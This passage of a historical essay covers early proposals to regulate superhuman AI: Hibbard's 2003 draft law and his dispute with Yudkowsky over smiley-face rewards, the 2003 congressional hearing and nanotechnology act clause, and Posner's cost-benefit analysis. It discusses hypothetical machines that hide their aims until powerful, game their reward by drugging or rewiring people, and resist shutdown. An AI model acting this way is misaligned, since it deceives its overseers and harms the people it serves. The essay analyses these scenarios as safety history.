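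The threshold for chip locks has held up less well. A PlayStation 5 carries out about 10¹³ operations per second, ten times the speed that Hibbard thought would be enough for the home, so his sales ban would restrict the console to inspected computing centres. A legislature could raise N as hardware improves, but N would then lose whatever connection it had to human intelligence.

N limits a machine's speed, whereas the European Union's AI Act counts the total operations used to train a model and imposes extra duties starting at 10²⁵. A machine running at N would take 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 317 years, to reach that total. To reach it in 100 days, a developer would need the equivalent of about 1,160 such machines.

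This makes Hibbard's limit by far the stricter of the two. Any single machine that performs 10²⁵ operations in less than 317 years must be faster than N, so his rule would cover every training run of that size that a company would realistically start, provided that the company's computers counted as one artifact. It would also cover many much smaller runs, since a machine just above N that learned for a year would perform about 3 × 10²² operations, roughly a three-hundredth of the European figure.

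A speed limit is easy to inspect because inspectors can work out how fast a machine is before anyone trains anything on it. But it misses slow machines that run for a long time, and groups of cooperating machines that each stay below N. A limit on the total computation used in training covers both cases if the developer keeps honest records. It doesn't count computation after training, so a developer would be allowed to run a million copies of a model trained just under the limit.

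Neither limit measures intelligence, and better software can make both ineffective. Hibbard recognized this. Another of his wild cards was that Novamente, Goertzel's AI project, might reach human level with 10¹¹ operations per second, a ten-thousandth of N. He also considered that a technology such as quantum computing might let anyone with $100 million build a machine capable of 10³⁰ operations per second. He answered that the strategy would have to adapt, which is sensible but would mean rewriting the law at short notice.

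### The mannequins

Yudkowsky replied on the day Hibbard sent the draft. He ignored the numbers and attacked the goal. A machine rewarded for signs of happiness in faces, voices and bodies, he wrote, would be satisfied by a drug he called "euphoride" or by "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". It would seem to work properly as long as it lacked the physical power to replace people, or calculated that it would lose the fight. After that, it would make "a nice, invisible, silent kill". Yudkowsky (2003), under the subject line *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, also cited the draft as evidence against Hibbard's faith in elected government. He wrote that the known bugs of democracy would lead to "predictable kills", and that Hibbard had just demonstrated one.

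The remark about timing is the most damaging part of this reply. A weak machine can produce happy faces only by pleasing people, so it behaves as its designers hoped, and an inspector who tested it at that stage would approve it.

Hibbard (2003) replied the next day, under the same subject line, that Yudkowsky was describing a simple loop of stimulus and response, not an intelligent mind. An intelligent machine, he argued, would have a model of the world and would learn from it to connect human happiness with family life, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He wrote that babies start by valuing warmth, milk and smiles, and that these simple values grow into a rich attachment to their mothers. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, he added, but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

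The example doesn't answer the objection. Hibbard wanted more from his wife than a certain sound, and evolution had given him other feelings that would make the doll repulsive. The machine in his draft would start with only one value. A better model of the world would help it find more ways to get its reward, and if mannequins earned the reward, a more intelligent machine would find that option sooner.

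Hibbard also made the better point that the same argument counts against any "grounded" definition of a machine's values, one that ties them to something the machine can observe. The Singularity Institute avoided the problem only by leaving its own goal ungrounded. In his critique of 9 May, Hibbard had complained that the institute's guidelines did not define words such as "good" and "mistaken", so a wealthy organisation could interpret them to suit itself.

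### The dispute over smiling faces

The argument started again in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom was editing. He quoted Hibbard's 2001 column, which had proposed the same kind of reward as the 2003 rule, and asked whether a superintelligence built that way would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

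The chapter also included a story about tanks, which Yudkowsky tells more fully in *Magical Categories* (2008), where he warns that it may not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network to recognise camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. The network then correctly sorted 100 new photographs, but it did no better than chance in the army's own tests. The researchers' tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

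In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected on 5 June that he had never proposed using a network like the army's. He wrote that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would certainly not mistake a smiley face for a person. Hibbard (2006) was blunter in *Reply to AIRisk*, on his website, where he accused Yudkowsky of assuming that a machine could be clever enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a drawing from a face.

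This misses the point a little. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, agreed on 12 June that the machine could tell the two apart, but the question was whether it would sort them into the categories that people intended. If all its training examples are smiling people on one side and dogs, cats and boats on the other, both "smiling people" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit the examples. The machine would classify a smiley face differently depending on which category it had learned, and the examples don't determine which one that is.

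A black-and-white picture two pixels wide and two high can take 16 forms, and there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to divide those 16 pictures into smiles and non-smiles. If a teacher labels ten of the pictures, 2⁶, or 64, of these divisions still fit every label. In Yudkowsky's essay the pictures are 256 pixels square, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible pictures, and the teacher can label only a vanishingly small fraction of them. How the machine classifies the rest depends on how it generalises, and more computing power doesn't make it generalise as its teachers would.

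Hibbard replied on 15 June that people largely agree on what counts as a human being, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the same categories. He was describing the design he had moved to in 2004, in which one learning process would keep updating its idea of human happiness, rewarded when people agreed with it, and another would choose actions that produced happiness as the first defined it. Yudkowsky (2006) had already written in *Two draft papers* on 6 June that he saw no relevant difference between this design and the old one. He argued in *Magical Categories* that the machine would make huge numbers of things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

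Hibbard was right that an intelligent machine would know what people mean. Current AI models can tell a drawing of a smile from a person and explain why only the person is happy. But knowing what people mean does not give a machine a reason to act on it. If its reward comes from a cruder test than its own understanding, the machine may pursue that reward even though it understands that its makers would be horrified. The 2004 design was still an improvement on the draft rule, because people could keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness as long as they could control it.

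Hibbard had by then abandoned the 2003 requirement. In *Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), he wrote on 7 June that he repudiated hard-wiring the recognition of people and their emotions. He asked Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger version with six conditions, which Yudkowsky called "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". The machine should recognise people and their feelings as accurately as any human, and keep relearning how. It should count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it had no motive to kill unhappy people. It should combine people's happiness by a method, such as averaging, that gave it no reason to change the number of people, and it should give unhappiness more weight than happiness. It should also model what makes each person happy in the long term and how people affect one another.

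That was rude, but the conditions do partly conflict. Suppose one person is dead and counts as 0, and another is perfectly happy and counts as 1. The average is one half. If the machine creates two more perfectly happy people, the average rises to three quarters. Counting the dead therefore restores the machine's incentive to increase the population, which averaging was meant to remove.

Robin Lee Powell, a list member, made the simpler objection that the machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) replied on 8 June, in *Two draft papers*, that hardly anyone would recognise the result as "long-term life satisfaction", the standard he had adopted the year before, and that the machine would share this judgement. He asked why it would do something that people could clearly see they did not want. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they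 want, whereas the machine would care only about making them happy. Hibbard's defence works as long as ordinary people remain the judges and the machine cannot change what they think.

### The error Hibbard admitted

Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that the machine would have a motive to do that. He wrote that an AI with his proposed goal would modify people so that it could more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He credited the general problem to the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey. A year earlier, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he had reported Dewey's argument that a machine given a goal by people will change its surroundings, which include people, to meet the goal without doing what its designers intended. Hibbard still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, but he called it "moot" now that he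 had admitted the real error.

Yudkowsky had made nearly the same criticism in *Magical Categories*, where he wrote that a machine that understood smiles perfectly would still wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard did not credit him, perhaps because the two had spent so long arguing about drawings.

Hibbard's solution in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* is to judge outcomes by people's current values. Suppose a machine can either help a lonely woman find friends or operate on her brain so that she loves being alone. If the machine's reward depends on how satisfied she is afterwards, it may choose the operation. Hibbard would have the machine model the woman as she is today and use that model to rate both futures. She would presumably be appalled by the operation, so the machine would gain nothing by performing it.

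In Hibbard's notation, *z′* is a possible future and *z*ₘ is the state of the world when the machine starts to act. The old score for person *d*, *u*_d(*z′*), applied her future values to her life in that future. The new score, *u*_d(*z*ₘ), applies her present values to the same life. The machine averages over everyone alive at the start, so creating extra people who are easy to please no longer raises the average. It also passes each person's score through a curve that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root, which gives the worst-off more weight. With the square root, raising a person's score from 0.04 to 0.09 adds 0.1 to the result, while raising it from 0.81 to 0.86 adds less than 0.03.

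The new design is far better than the 2003 rule, but it has drawbacks that Hibbard recognised. He thought it would be a catastrophe if machines kept serving people's old values after people had changed, just as nobody would want the present world to follow the prejudices of past centuries. The machine therefore has to update its record of human values from time to time, and by then it will have influenced them. The machine must also know every person well enough to predict their opinion of any conceivable future. Hibbard called this "extremely intrusive" and said it did not match his own somewhat libertarian instincts.

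### Objections to any rule that prescribes a goal

Some of these objections apply only to Hibbard's wording. A better draft could have defined what counts as an operation, allowed a reward for accurate prediction, and replaced facial expressions with a sign of happiness that is harder to fake. Legislators could have revised N every few years.

Other objections would apply whatever goal the law prescribed. An enforceable law has to name something an inspector can check, which is usually only a sign of what people want. An inspector could easily check for happy faces, but they are the wrong goal. Nobody knows how to look inside a machine and confirm that it is pursuing human well-being, which is closer to the right one. Watching the machine's behaviour is not enough, because a machine with the wrong goal may behave well until it is powerful.

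A prescribed goal also forces every law-abiding project to repeat any mistake in it. If projects choose their own designs, one may discover a flaw before the others copy it. The 2003 draft would have made the alternative designs illegal. Hibbard wrote in June 2006 that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper, but his draft law would have required every builder to use that paper's central idea.

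These objections weaken the goal more than the enforcement plan. Licences, embedded inspectors and controls on chips do not depend on making happiness the goal, and a legislature could have adopted them while leaving the goal open. Designers would then have had to show inspectors why they expected their machine to be safe, but the law would not have prescribed the answer. Hibbard came to doubt that anyone could prove a machine safe. In 2014 he recommended estimating and minimising the probability of failure, and testing each system in a simulated world before release.

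People who reject laws that prescribe goals still have to choose a goal, and this was a difficulty for Yudkowsky too. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (May 2006), Hibbard pointed out that Yudkowsky insisted on a particular friendly design but despised the idea of a government enforcing it. He reasonably asked whether the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how anyone would enforce the design.

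In 2014 Hibbard argued that the people who design and manage advanced AI act on behalf of all humanity, that law and public opinion should recognise this, and that their work should be open to the public. This later political request did not require agreement on a goal. His web page *The Reductionist Apocalypse* lists a May 2023 article calling for AI on the internet to be transparent. The New York Times and The Guardian turned the article down.

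## Superhuman AI in the US Congress, 2003 to 2007

On 9 April 2003, seven weeks before Hibbard posted his draft rule, Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, asked a panel of experts at a House Science Committee hearing when machines would outthink people. Within eight months, a clause on superhuman AI was part of federal law. The clause was in a nanotechnology bill that offered several hundred million dollars a year for research and had sponsors in both parties, so the bill would very likely have passed without it.

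Joy's essay helped prompt the hearing. The background paper printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) credits Joy with starting a debate, but adds that many experts thought his predictions belonged in science fiction. It also mentions *Prey*, Michael Crichton's 2002 novel about swarms of intelligent microscopic robots. The committee's chairman, the New York Republican Sherwood Boehlert, worried about the effects of the argument over runaway replicators, not about the replicators themselves. Several members had watched Europeans turn against genetically modified food and did not want the same to happen to nanotechnology. Most of the discussion was therefore about public acceptance, and Sherman was the one who pressed the witnesses about superhuman intelligence.

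### When AI would surpass people

The committee heard four witnesses. Only Kurzweil had made a career in AI. Vicki Colvin, a chemist, ran a centre at Rice University on nanotechnology's effects on living things and the environment. Langdon Winner was a political scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and Christine Peterson was president of the Foresight Institute.

Sherman spent most of his five minutes on a speech. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe", more so than nuclear fusion, because intelligence had produced the fusion bomb. He pointed out that the need to stop nuclear weapons from spreading arose less than a decade after Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt about nuclear explosions. He said intelligence had last increased when Cro-Magnon met Neanderthal, and he wondered whether the next kind would be "our prodigy or our competitor" or a bit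 of both.

He then asked each witness how many years it would take any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than that of any known human. Kurzweil answered 26 years (2029), Colvin 45 (2048), and Peterson 25 to 30 (2028 to 2033). Winner said, "Actually, I hope never."

These answers are weaker evidence than they look. Just before asking, Sherman had told the panel that Kurzweil expected machines to surpass people in roughly thirty years, which gave the others a number to start from. He also advised them to pick a figure too far off for anyone to hold them to it, "because we will forget your answer in less than a decade". Colvin said later in the hearing that technology forecasting was "a dangerous game" and that such distant possibilities were hard to study accurately, so her figure of 45 was probably little more than a polite guess. Winner was expressing a wish rather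 than making a forecast. Of the other two, Kurzweil had a model, and Peterson had followed nanotechnology for over twenty years but was not an AI researcher.

None of the dates has arrived, but the two early forecasts have held up rather well. As of December 2026, AI systems outperform nearly everyone at many kinds of mental work, including some research mathematics, though they do not yet surpass the best people at everything. A forecast of 2029 or 2033 no longer seems eccentric, and Colvin's forecast of 2048 may well prove too late.

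The panel's discussion was less accurate about how the machines would come about. Sherman said Kurzweil expected them to come from reverse engineering the human brain, and the panel discussed superhuman intelligence as a product of nanotechnology. Developers instead built today's leading models by training large networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, without copying the brain in detail. Nanotechnology did supply the hardware in a loose sense, since chips have parts measured in nanometres. Kurzweil noted in his written testimony that the electronics of 2003 already qualified as nanotechnology by some definitions.

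Winner answered as he did because he thought research at this scale was "plowing onward to create a successor species", and that ordinary people would be deeply distressed when they found out. He asked why public money should pay for it. Kurzweil replied that people with Parkinson's disease already had computers in their brains, and that the outcome would be an enhanced human species, not a successor. Warwick and More had hoped for the same merger, and Kurzweil gave the committee no more reason than they had given to expect the human half to keep up with the machine half. Peterson was surprised that anyone had raised the subject in Congress. She said that a picture of the world in thirty years was certainly wrong if it didn't sound like science fiction, though one that did might be wrong too.

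### Kurzweil against relinquishment

Kurzweil's case against relinquishment mostly repeated what he had written in 2000. He added that giving up nanotechnology would mean giving up practically all technology, which only a totalitarian state could enforce. He was also more open about how his preferred safeguards could fail.

Kurzweil concluded that any protection works only up to a certain level of sophistication, so defenders must stay at least a step ahead. His example was Merkle's broadcast architecture, in which devices receive their copying instructions from a server. Somebody could alter a device to keep those instructions and pass them on to its copies. Designers could prevent this by giving the device too little memory to hold them, but an attacker could add memory. Designers could also encrypt the instructions and make them expire, but people had already stripped similar protection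 from music files.

That may be good advice about terrorists, but it is less reassuring about superintelligence, because people cannot count on staying a step ahead of an opponent smarter than they are. Kurzweil also thought it was too early to build specific defences against dangerous nanotechnology, since nobody yet had more than a general idea of the threat. Critics of early AI regulation could have made the same point.

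Winner objected to Kurzweil's favourite comparison, the successful fight against computer viruses. A computer virus stays inside computer systems, he said, whereas the products of nanotechnology would enter people's bodies and the natural world. He proposed judging a technology partly by whether its effects can be undone, and testing new technologies in a confined setting before releasing them. He was not talking about AI, but the first proposal suits it well, because an AI that people can no longer correct or stop would be a clear case of irreversible harm. Vinge's doubts about confining a clever machine would apply to the second.

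By the end, Kurzweil had moved some way towards supporting regulation. He told the committee that it should not fund certain narrow tasks, such as making common flu viruses more destructive, and that the government needed to deal with particularly dangerous things "through regulation". As in 2000, he did not name any such task in AI.

David Wu, an Oregon Democrat on the committee, made the boldest remark about regulation. He observed that the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty is in many respects a ban on experiments, that many nations had agreed to it, and that some people believed it had done good. He put the church's treatment of Galileo at the other extreme. He said that scientists and engineers do not get a stronger vote than anyone else on where to draw such lines, and that drawing them was Congress's business, but he did not propose a line for AI. Wu was right that governments have sometimes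 banned experiments successfully, though a ban on AI experiments would be much harder to check.

### Citizen panels and 5 per cent of the budget

Winner's main proposal was that Congress include ordinary citizens in these decisions by setting up small panels of people with no stake in the outcome, chosen much as courts choose juries. The panels would read documents, question the researchers, hear arguments from several sides, and write reports with policy advice. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had already paid for some experiments of this kind.

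He argued that the public pays for the research and will live with the results, so it ought to have a say before the products reach the market. He also distrusted paying ethicists instead, which he mocked as a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act". Ethicists who work alongside researchers do not like to offend them, he said, and so tend to raise only trivial questions. His proposal answers some of the contempt for voters that Hibbard met on the SL4 list a few weeks later, because a panel that has spent days with the evidence is better informed than the average voter. Its members are also not seeking grants. But the panel can only give advice, and if the experts disagree about whether a danger is real, as they did about superintelligence, it has no special way to tell who is right.

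Colvin asked for 5 per cent of nanotechnology research funds to go to studies of its effects on society, ethics and the environment, though her written statement suggested starting with the 3 to 5 per cent the Human Genome Project had used. Kurzweil endorsed the same range. Colvin guessed that less than 1 per cent of the nearly $1 billion the government planned to spend that year was going to such work. The Environmental Protection Agency had received more than a hundred proposals when it asked for useful applications of nanotechnology, but only a handful when it offered smaller grants to study environmental harm. Boehlert added that the NSF had invited research on social effects in 2001, received few proposals and funded none.

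Those figures are a good argument for a fixed share, because scientists plainly weren't going to study the risks voluntarily. As Colvin put it, most of them would rather cure cancer than discover that a new material might cause it. But her case had little to do with AI. She was worried about sunscreen containing tiny ceramic particles, and about people who swallowed fine silver for their health and turned blue. She also feared a public backlash like the one against modified crops, which she described as a slide from "wow" to "yuck" to "bankrupt". She wanted the money spent on these near-term dangers, so even if Congress had agreed, superhuman AI would have had to compete with them for funding.

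Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, objected to the whole idea because he thought it would put "sociology and literature majors" in charge of engineers' goals, add bureaucracy to science, and give a platform to the "nuts" who had caused trouble in Europe. Kurzweil answered that open debate was not the same as regulation, and that a panel was better than a collapse of confidence like the one in genetically modified food. Sherman replied that poets had made people want to go into space long before Rohrabacher's subcommittee paid for it. Rohrabacher's concern about delay was reasonable, but nobody had proposed giving the panels or the social scientists a veto.

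### The markup of 1 May 2003

The committee met on 1 May to amend the bill, a stage called markup. The official account is in the House Committee on Science's report accompanying the bill to the full House, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003).

Sherman won three amendments, all by voice vote. One made clear that research on social and ethical concerns should cover the environment and the possible development of "nonhuman intelligence". Another, which he offered with Chris Bell of Texas, required the government's annual report to include its spending on such research. The third required the National Academy of Sciences to study, within six years, whether safe nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies. The study's subjects included self-replicating machines, devices to extend the human brain, and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI.

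Sherman and Bell then proposed reserving at least 5 per cent of the money for studying social and ethical implications, but the committee rejected the proposal. It also defeated an amendment by Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas that would have required citizen panels. These were also voice votes, so the report does not show how each member voted. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) describes a spirited argument over whether Congress should fix an amount at all, and says that members "festooned" the bill with extras, including nonhuman intelligence.

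The bill authorised $2.36 billion over three years, so 5 per cent would have come to about $118 million. The committee was willing to name superhuman intelligence as a concern, but not to guarantee money for any social concern. Sherman told The Hill, for its article *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?*, that nanotechnology was "every bit as explosive as nuclear weapons" and that the vote took away money for exploring "where we are going as a species".

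The same article shows that Sherman was at least as worried about genetic engineering as about computers. He asked whether people would recognise "a 900-pound entity with two 50-pound brains" as one of them, and whether they would play soccer with it. He thought one of humanity's last important choices might be whether to be replaced by an engineered organism or a computer. Genetic engineers, he said, start with material that is already self-aware and ambitious, whereas nobody knew whether a computer could be either. He also returned to Einstein, who gave Roosevelt about six years' notice of the atomic bomb, and thought the Einsteins of his own day owed society more notice than that.

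In its commentary on the bill, the committee went a little further than the amendment and asked for work on technologies that might create "entities with intelligence surpassing that of the average human today". This threshold is much lower than the one in Sherman's question to the witnesses, since about half of all people already exceed it.

### What the law requires

The House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to NIH's summary, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. The Senate had its own bill, and in November both chambers agreed on a combined text. President Bush signed it on 3 December 2003 as Public Law 108-153, the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003).

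Sherman's concern survived in section 2(b)(10), with clearer wording. Instead of "nonhuman intelligence", which could include the intelligence of animals, the Act refers to using nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It requires the government's nanotechnology programme to ensure that these and other ethical, legal, environmental and social concerns are considered as the technology is developed.

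The programme must do this in four ways. It must set up research to identify the concerns and spread the results widely. The nanotechnology research centres it funds must include activities on the subject. It must combine this research with the technical work as far as possible. It must also hold regular public discussions through such means as "citizens' panels, consensus conferences, and educational events, as appropriate". The law therefore included Winner's panels, which the House committee had rejected, but only as one option, and an agency could satisfy the wording with a public lecture instead.

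The duties in Section 2(b)(10) fall on the federal nanotechnology programme. The section does not restrict research or require a developer to get a licence, report a project, pass a test or stop. A company that built a superhuman AI without the programme's money would have no duties under it. Even within the programme, the clause covers AI only where nanotechnology helps to develop it, so a breakthrough in software would arguably fall outside. Because the clause requires superhuman AI to be "considered", officials could comply by thinking about it, deciding that it was a long way off, and carrying on. The same list of programme activities includes ensuring American leadership in nanotechnology and speeding its use by private companies.

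Other parts of the Act give the clause some support. An advisory panel has to judge whether the programme deals adequately with social and ethical concerns, and the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, has to do the same every three years. The council's first review was due by June 2005, much sooner than the six years the House had allowed. Section 5(c) also requires the council to do a one-time study of responsible development, with AI last on a list of six subjects. Section 9 provides for an American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center to study the social effects and recommend ways to prevent problems.

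The Act authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies but reserved no share for social and ethical concerns. A 5 per cent rule would have set aside about $184 million. The yearly budget report must give each agency's spending on these concerns, but only as one total, so Congress could not tell from that figure whether any of the money had gone to superhuman AI.

### What came of the clause

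Work on superhuman AI could have appeared in the research centres, the preparedness centre or the National Research Council's study. In 2005 the NSF began funding two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. One of Arizona State's themes was human identity and enhancement, which is close to the half of the clause about improving human intelligence. The council's first review, *A Matter of Size* (2006), found that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing could eventually do. Its section on responsible development was largely about the health and environmental risks of new materials.

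No federal study specifically on superhuman AI has come to light. The hearing transcript, the committee's report, the Act and the press coverage of the markup contain an order to consider the subject but no sign that anyone carried it out. But these documents all date from 2003, so they cannot rule out that the centres or the council studied it later. People who write about AI risk would probably know of a substantial government study by now, but they could easily have missed a few pages in a long review.

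The way Congress arranged the work made neglect of Sherman's question likely. He had attached it to the nanotechnology bill, which was moving, so it went to experts in a different field. Colvin had urged that nanotechnology researchers review every proposal on social effects to judge whether the future it described was realistic. The committee's report likewise called for the studies to be tied closely to technical research, so that they would take account of what was feasible. This is a sensible check on a proposal about nanoparticles, but a chemist who makes nanoparticles has no particular insight into when a computer will outthink people, and might reasonably turn down a proposal on that subject as too remote.

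### "Engineered Intelligence"

Sherman kept raising the subject after the Act passed. His fullest statement is a speech called "Engineered Intelligence", a term he used for minds beyond the human level created by either computer engineers or genetic engineers.

Sherman made his one practical request to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research and a major funder of computing. He urged it to make computers as useful as possible but to avoid giving them self-awareness or ambition if it could. By ambition he meant roughly a wish to survive and to change the world in order to do so. DARPA was a sensible choice because an agency that funds research can attach conditions to its grants without waiting for a law, as the NIH had done with gene splicing.

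The request would have been hard to meet because nobody had a test for self-awareness. Sherman, like Warwick's critics, also overlooked that a machine can resist being switched off without having human-like ambition. A better request would have been for machines that accept correction and shutdown whatever their task, but nobody at DARPA or anywhere else knew how to guarantee that either.

Sherman also wanted a pause. He thought that with careful planning, people could get the benefits of powerful computers and biotechnology without creating a new level of intelligence, and that society could then stop and decide whether to create one. This was milder than Joy's relinquishment because the useful research would continue. Sherman was among those who wanted to study the issue first and decide on limits later. He did not say who would order the pause, how other countries would join it, or how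 anyone would know when to begin it.

The plan depends on separating usefulness from intelligence, which has turned out to be difficult. Customers in 2026 pay for AI models largely for their ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Each improvement in that ability makes the models more useful and brings them closer to the level at which Sherman wanted to stop. Bostrom predicted this in 1998.

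Sherman's last worry was that society would waste the few decades it had to think about engineered intelligence, which was far longer than the six years between Einstein's letter and Hiroshima. By Kurzweil's estimate, that time would run out in 2029. In December 2026, several bills that would let the government block dangerous AI models were before Congress, but none had become law.

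## Lawyers, futurists and AI researchers consider regulation, 2004 to 2013

While Sherman was asking Congress to think about superhuman intelligence, Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago, tried to work out how much attention unlikely disasters deserve. Posner was a leading figure in law and economics, which judges legal rules by their costs and benefits. His book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) applies that method to asteroids, physics experiments, climate change and engineered germs, and also touches on machines that outthink people.

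### The price of extinction

Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that loss. When the loss is human lives, economists need a price for a life, which they usually infer from how much money people want for accepting a risk. If someone wants $7,000 to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, the implied value of that life is $7 million. Stone (2005) explains in *Anti-Prognostication* that Posner cut the figure to $50,000 for the very smallest risks because people mostly ignore them. Posner then doubled the world population of six billion as a rough allowance for future generations, and put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion.

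Posner tried this on a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. A few physicists had wondered whether its collisions could create a "strangelet", a particle that might convert all the matter it touched, and eventually the whole Earth, into strange matter. Posner valued the collider's benefits at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion, a gain of $400 million. He then assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year. That adds an expected loss of $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the machine's ten-year life after discounting. The gain becomes a loss of $100 million, so by this calculation the collider should close.

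The result depends almost entirely on the assumed probability. Parson (2007) showed in *The Big One* that a European safety team's upper limit of 1 in 500 million a year reduces the expected loss to about $10 million, which makes the collider worth running after all. Physicists could set such limits because cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, but nobody could point to similar evidence for superintelligence.

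When the probability of a disaster was unknown, Posner calculated the probability implied by society's spending on prevention, dividing that spending by what the disaster would cost. Governments spent about $4 million a year on asteroids. An impact that killed 1.5 billion people would cost $3 quadrillion at $2 million a life, so the spending makes sense only if the annual chance of such an impact is roughly 1 in 800 million. Astronomers put it nearer 1 in 250,000, and Posner concluded that governments should spend more.

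Posner did not do this calculation for AI. On his figures, an annual risk of only 1 in 600 million would justify spending $1 million a year to prevent extinction by machines. But in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner, 2006), he insisted on comparing the annual cost of protection with the annual expected loss. That works for tsunamis, which are about as likely in one year as in the next. The risk from superintelligence was practically nil in 2004 because no such machine was close, so a strict annual comparison would have favored waiting, even if precautions take decades to prepare.

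Parson also objected that the backwards sum leaves out whether spending reduces the risk. If spending 1 per cent more on prevention lowers the risk by *a* per cent, the best budget is *a* times the expected loss, which equals the expected loss only if *a* is 1. If no available measure reduces the risk, *a* is zero and so is the right budget. The dispute over AI regulation was largely about *a*. Yudkowsky and Hibbard agreed that the loss would be enormous but disagreed about whether a law would make it less likely.

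### Posner on machines and institutions

Posner took intelligent machines more seriously than most lawyers did. The passages in MIRI's *Richard Posner on AI Dangers* show that he expected robots to match and then exceed human intelligence, perhaps within decades, "not centuries". He thought people might become "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees", of as little interest to robots as other primates are to people. He also saw that a robot could be dangerous without being conscious, and might be "indiscriminately destructive" unless its makers programmed it carefully. MIRI found no sign that he had read Good, Moravec, Joy or Yudkowsky. If he hadn't, he reached many of the same conclusions with little more than Kurzweil to go on, which is mild evidence that people can reach them without belonging to a particular circle.

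According to Parson, though, Posner soon set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of scientific advance. Posner thought the obstacle was software, not hardware, and Stone suspected that he overestimated this obstacle. In *Catastrophe*, an investor who blogs as Peter (2005) was disappointed at how little space Posner gave AI, and guessed that Posner saw an engineering problem that better laws were unlikely to solve.

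Even so, Posner listed AI among possible scientific accidents, and wrote of that whole class that "slowing down technology may therefore be the right response". This is the nearest he came to proposing a limit on AI research. His actual proposals were institutions:

- a science court, in which judges with scientific training would dispense with juries and discuss the technical facts around a table with neutrally chosen scientists;
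- a requirement that law students show competence in a natural science;
- a centre for assessing catastrophic risks and responding to them;
- an international environmental agency under the United Nations, meant for climate change.

Mises Daily, a libertarian outlet critical of his reliance on the state, reports that he also proposed a federal agency to weigh the costs and benefits of each risky scientific project.

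Stone presents the court and the training as remedies for AI risk, but a court is badly suited to that purpose. Courts mostly act after somebody complains, and after a real loss of control there may be nobody able to sue. An agency that reviews projects before they start is a better idea, although in 2004 it would have had trouble deciding which AI projects to review. Posner belongs with those who wanted study first. Stone says that Posner offered his policies for discussion, not immediate action, and Peter found even Posner's comments on the science court ambivalent.

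Baruch Fischhoff, who studies how people judge risks, approved of using economics to inform decisions without dictating them. In *Thinking about the indeterminate* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2005), he said the weakest link in the argument was that nobody knows how large these risks are, so nobody can be sure that society does too little about them. Parson thought that when the only way to reduce a risk is to restrict research, people will decide based on the kind of society they want and then use the numbers to justify their decision. This describes the quarrel between Joy and More fairly well.

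Posner's most useful point for AI may be his complaint about the safety review at Brookhaven. The laboratory picked the four reviewers itself, and their careers stood to benefit from the collider. According to the abstract of his chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, protective measures "cannot be left to scientists".

### A summit without a regulator

In May 2006 Stanford University hosted the Singularity Summit, a public meeting on machines that surpass people. Hibbard had drafted an AI law in 2003. Three days before the summit, he complained in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006) that no speaker would argue for government regulation, and asked only that the view be represented.

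Hibbard reviewed each speaker's position. Yudkowsky opposed regulation. Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, wanted to ban the new technologies. Kurzweil favoured rules for biotechnology and nanotechnology but had written that a greater intelligence "will always find a way to circumvent measures" devised by a lesser one. Bostrom might support regulation, but Hibbard knew of nothing he had written in favour of regulating AI. If Hibbard read them correctly, the programme covered a ban and no regulation but no position in between, which was an odd omission for a meeting meant to inform the public.

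Hibbard thought the obvious speaker was James Hughes, a sociologist who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Hughes replied within the hour under the same heading, *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hughes, 2006), and suggested another possible speaker, Gary Marchant, who had written about global regulation of genetics and nanotechnology. Hughes agreed that people discussing superintelligence had paid too little attention to regulation. He argued that advocates of technology should expect calls for "complete prohibition" and, before those calls came, propose moderate rules that reduce the risk of hostile or runaway AI.

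This is a shrewd argument to put to people who dislike regulation, because it appeals to what they want. But a rule meant to prevent a ban has to reassure the public, and a reassuring rule is not always effective. Hughes also wanted the rules to reduce the danger, but the two aims could conflict if an effective rule turned out to be expensive.

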